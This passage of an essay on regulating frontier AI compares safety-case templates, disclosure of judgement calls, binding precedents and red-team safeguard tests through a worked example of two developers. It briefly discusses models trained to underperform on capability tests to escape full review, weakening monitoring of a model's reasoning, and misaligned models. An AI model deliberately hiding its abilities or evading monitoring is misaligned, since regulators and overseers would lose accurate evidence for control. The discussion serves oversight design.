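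Each step depends on assumptions that need their own evidence, for example that the tasks resemble real attacks and that the testers drew out the model's full capabilities. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", or ways the argument could fail, such as the possibility that commercial pressure might lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on. With the template, a reviewer could see at once that A had evidence for its choice of tasks and B had none, although the template doesn't make the two developers' scores comparable.

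Templates, like tests, can become outdated. This template assumes that the model lacks dangerous abilities, so it would be of little use for Astra, whose developer couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in August 2026. Developers of such models need templates for arguments about safeguards.

Later work has tried to make templates easier to share. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests standardising templates that would suit several developers or model versions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* warns that one team's "robustness claim" may mean something quite different from another's. It therefore proposes a common vocabulary, and a registry where oversight bodies could store and compare approved safety cases. However, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say that nobody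 can yet write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI, though they hope that drafting templates will help solve some of the open problems.

Martino Lena would standardise only what developers have to disclose. She thinks fixed safety standards are too optimistic while the technology changes so fast. She wants the EU's AI Office to publish a taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers make judgement calls, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. At each point, a developer would have to state its choice and the principle behind it. For example, OpenAI found that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Under the taxonomy, every developer would have to say what it does when monitoring gets worse, and the AI Office could see whether OpenAI's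 choice was unusual.

This is probably the easiest of the five to introduce, because the regulator only has to know which choices developers face, not which answers are right. It is also the weakest protection, because a developer could disclose a reckless choice, give a bland reason for it and carry on.

If decisions are binding, the regulator publishes each one with its reasons and must follow it in similar cases or explain why not. The FDA does something like this when it sets special controls for a new type of device and then applies them to later devices of that type. The regulator can study the first case closely and decide later ones more quickly. But a mistake in the first decision would spread to the rest, and slight differences between each case and the one before might add up. An expiry date on each decision would limit both problems.

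Precedents are fair only if everyone can read them. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish its testing framework. Large companies had read it in a government preview that largely left out open-source developers.

### A and B in one combined review

Suppose developers A and B submit their models to a regulator that uses all five designs (the numbers are invented). Neither model may raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack by more than a stated amount. If novices can complete at least half of a fixed set of laboratory tasks with a model's help, its safeguards must withstand an expert team for 200 hours. As in the bank example, the regulator may lower that requirement by up to 27.5% for a developer that makes a good argument, so both developers face a common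 floor of 145 hours.

Novices using A's model complete 40% of the tasks. A threshold alone would require nothing more of A, but under the combined system A must also argue that the score reflects what the model can do. In its list of judgement calls, A discloses that it trained the model to avoid certain kinds of laboratory question. The reviewers write 30 tasks of a different kind, and novices complete 18 of them, or 60%. A's model therefore needs strong safeguards, but its current ones last only 90 hours, so the regulator refuses approval. A can return to the same reviewers once it has improved the safeguards.

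Novices complete 70% of the original tasks with B's model, and its safeguards last 160 hours. B argues that it should get credit for blocking new attacks within two days. The reviewers try three new attacks without warning, and B blocks each one in time. They grant the full reduction, which lowers the requirement from 200 hours to 145, so B passes. If its repairs later take longer than two days, the requirement returns to 200 hours, and B has to strengthen its safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer whose safeguards lasted 120 hours would have failed even with the full reduction.

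| | Same for A and B | Argued by each developer | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main claim** | The limit on added risk | Why its evidence shows that the model meets the limit | The limit and an outline of the argument |
| **Ability test** | Tasks, software, scoring and the 50% trigger | Why the score reflects what the model can do | Scores, but not the tasks |
| **Safeguard test** | The attackers' skill, the 200-hour requirement and the 145-hour floor | Why other protections justify a reduction | Hours and any reduction, but not the attacks that worked |
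| **Judgement calls** | The list of choices to disclose | The reason for each choice | Choices and reasons |
| **Verdict** | Random assignment of reviewers and the rule for unclear evidence | Replies to the reviewers' objections | Verdict, main objections, replies and the kinds of evidence withheld |

The public can compare 40% with 70% and 90 hours with 160, but it has nothing to compare with A's 60% because B never took the extra tasks. The regulator could add similar tasks to the next common test, so that what reviewers learn from one developer improves the test for everyone. The decision on B also sets a precedent. If another developer shows it can block new attacks in two days, the regulator has to offer it the same reduction or explain how its case differs.

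### Will developers aim for the minimum?

If a rule requires safeguards to last 200 hours, a developer has less reason to make them last 300. Suppose five developers have safeguards that last 100, 150, 250, 300 and 350 hours, and after the rule they all settle at 200. The average falls from 230 hours to 200. But attackers who can choose between equally capable models will choose the one with the weakest safeguards, and the weakest now last 200 hours instead of 100. A common minimum can therefore make people safer from misuse even if no developer exceeds it.

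The argument doesn't work for a model that causes harm without an attacker. Each misaligned model is a separate danger, so if careful developers relax their standards, they may add more risk than other developers' improvements remove. Floors therefore work better against misuse than against misalignment. Publishing scores would give developers some reason to stay above the floor.

### Will templates turn into forms?

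A developer could fill in every box in the template without thinking hard about its own system. Buhl and colleagues note that critics already say safety cases give false assurance, and a form that looks complete could make this worse. Goemans and colleagues concede that it is hard to know whether any analysis has covered all the relevant ways to cause harm, and the template can't remove that uncertainty.

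The template's defeaters help because a developer has to explain why each of these known weaknesses doesn't apply. A regulator could also require every developer to name at least one serious hazard that the template leaves out, and have reviewers look for another. These added hazards would be hard to copy from a rival's form, and the regulator could use them to see where the template needs revision.

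### Are there enough reviewers?

Using a common threshold to decide which models need a full review could save reviewers' time. In the earlier example, a threshold took 24 person-months to write and two to apply to each model, while a full review took eight. Reviewing 12 models in full would take 96 person-months. Testing all 12 and fully reviewing only the four with the worst results would take 80, with 24 to write the threshold, 24 to apply it and 32 for the full reviews. The combination saves time if fewer than six of the 12 models need a full review.

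But A's model would not have had a full review under this plan, because its first score was only 40%. The regulator could also review one of the eight low-scoring models, chosen at random, which would bring the total to 88 person-months. A developer that had trained its model to do badly on the test would then have only a one-in-eight chance of a full review, so the regulator would need severe penalties for deliberately hiding a model's abilities.

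### Sharing safety cases with rivals

Developers could learn a lot from each other's safety cases, but these documents contain trade secrets and information that could help attackers. A registry could give reviewers the full documents, other developers the outlines along with warnings about new attacks, and the public the scores and verdicts. But the registry would also hold descriptions of every developer's weaknesses in one place, making it an attractive target for spies. The most dangerous details might be safer if reviewers could read them only on the developer's premises.

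Cooperation also raises an antitrust problem, since competitors usually can't agree to limit what they sell. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

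Most of the experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Guidance seems better suited to sharing safety cases, because a broad exemption could also protect companies that used safety as a reason to delay products or keep out a rival. Regulators could tell developers that they may warn each other about an attack that gets past their filters, for example, but should not exchange release dates or prices.

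Developers could also avoid much of the problem by sending their safety cases to the regulator instead of to each other. The regulator could remove commercial details before passing on a warning, and it could set the common floor after public consultation. If developers negotiated the floor privately, they would face a greater legal risk and could choose one their own models already met.
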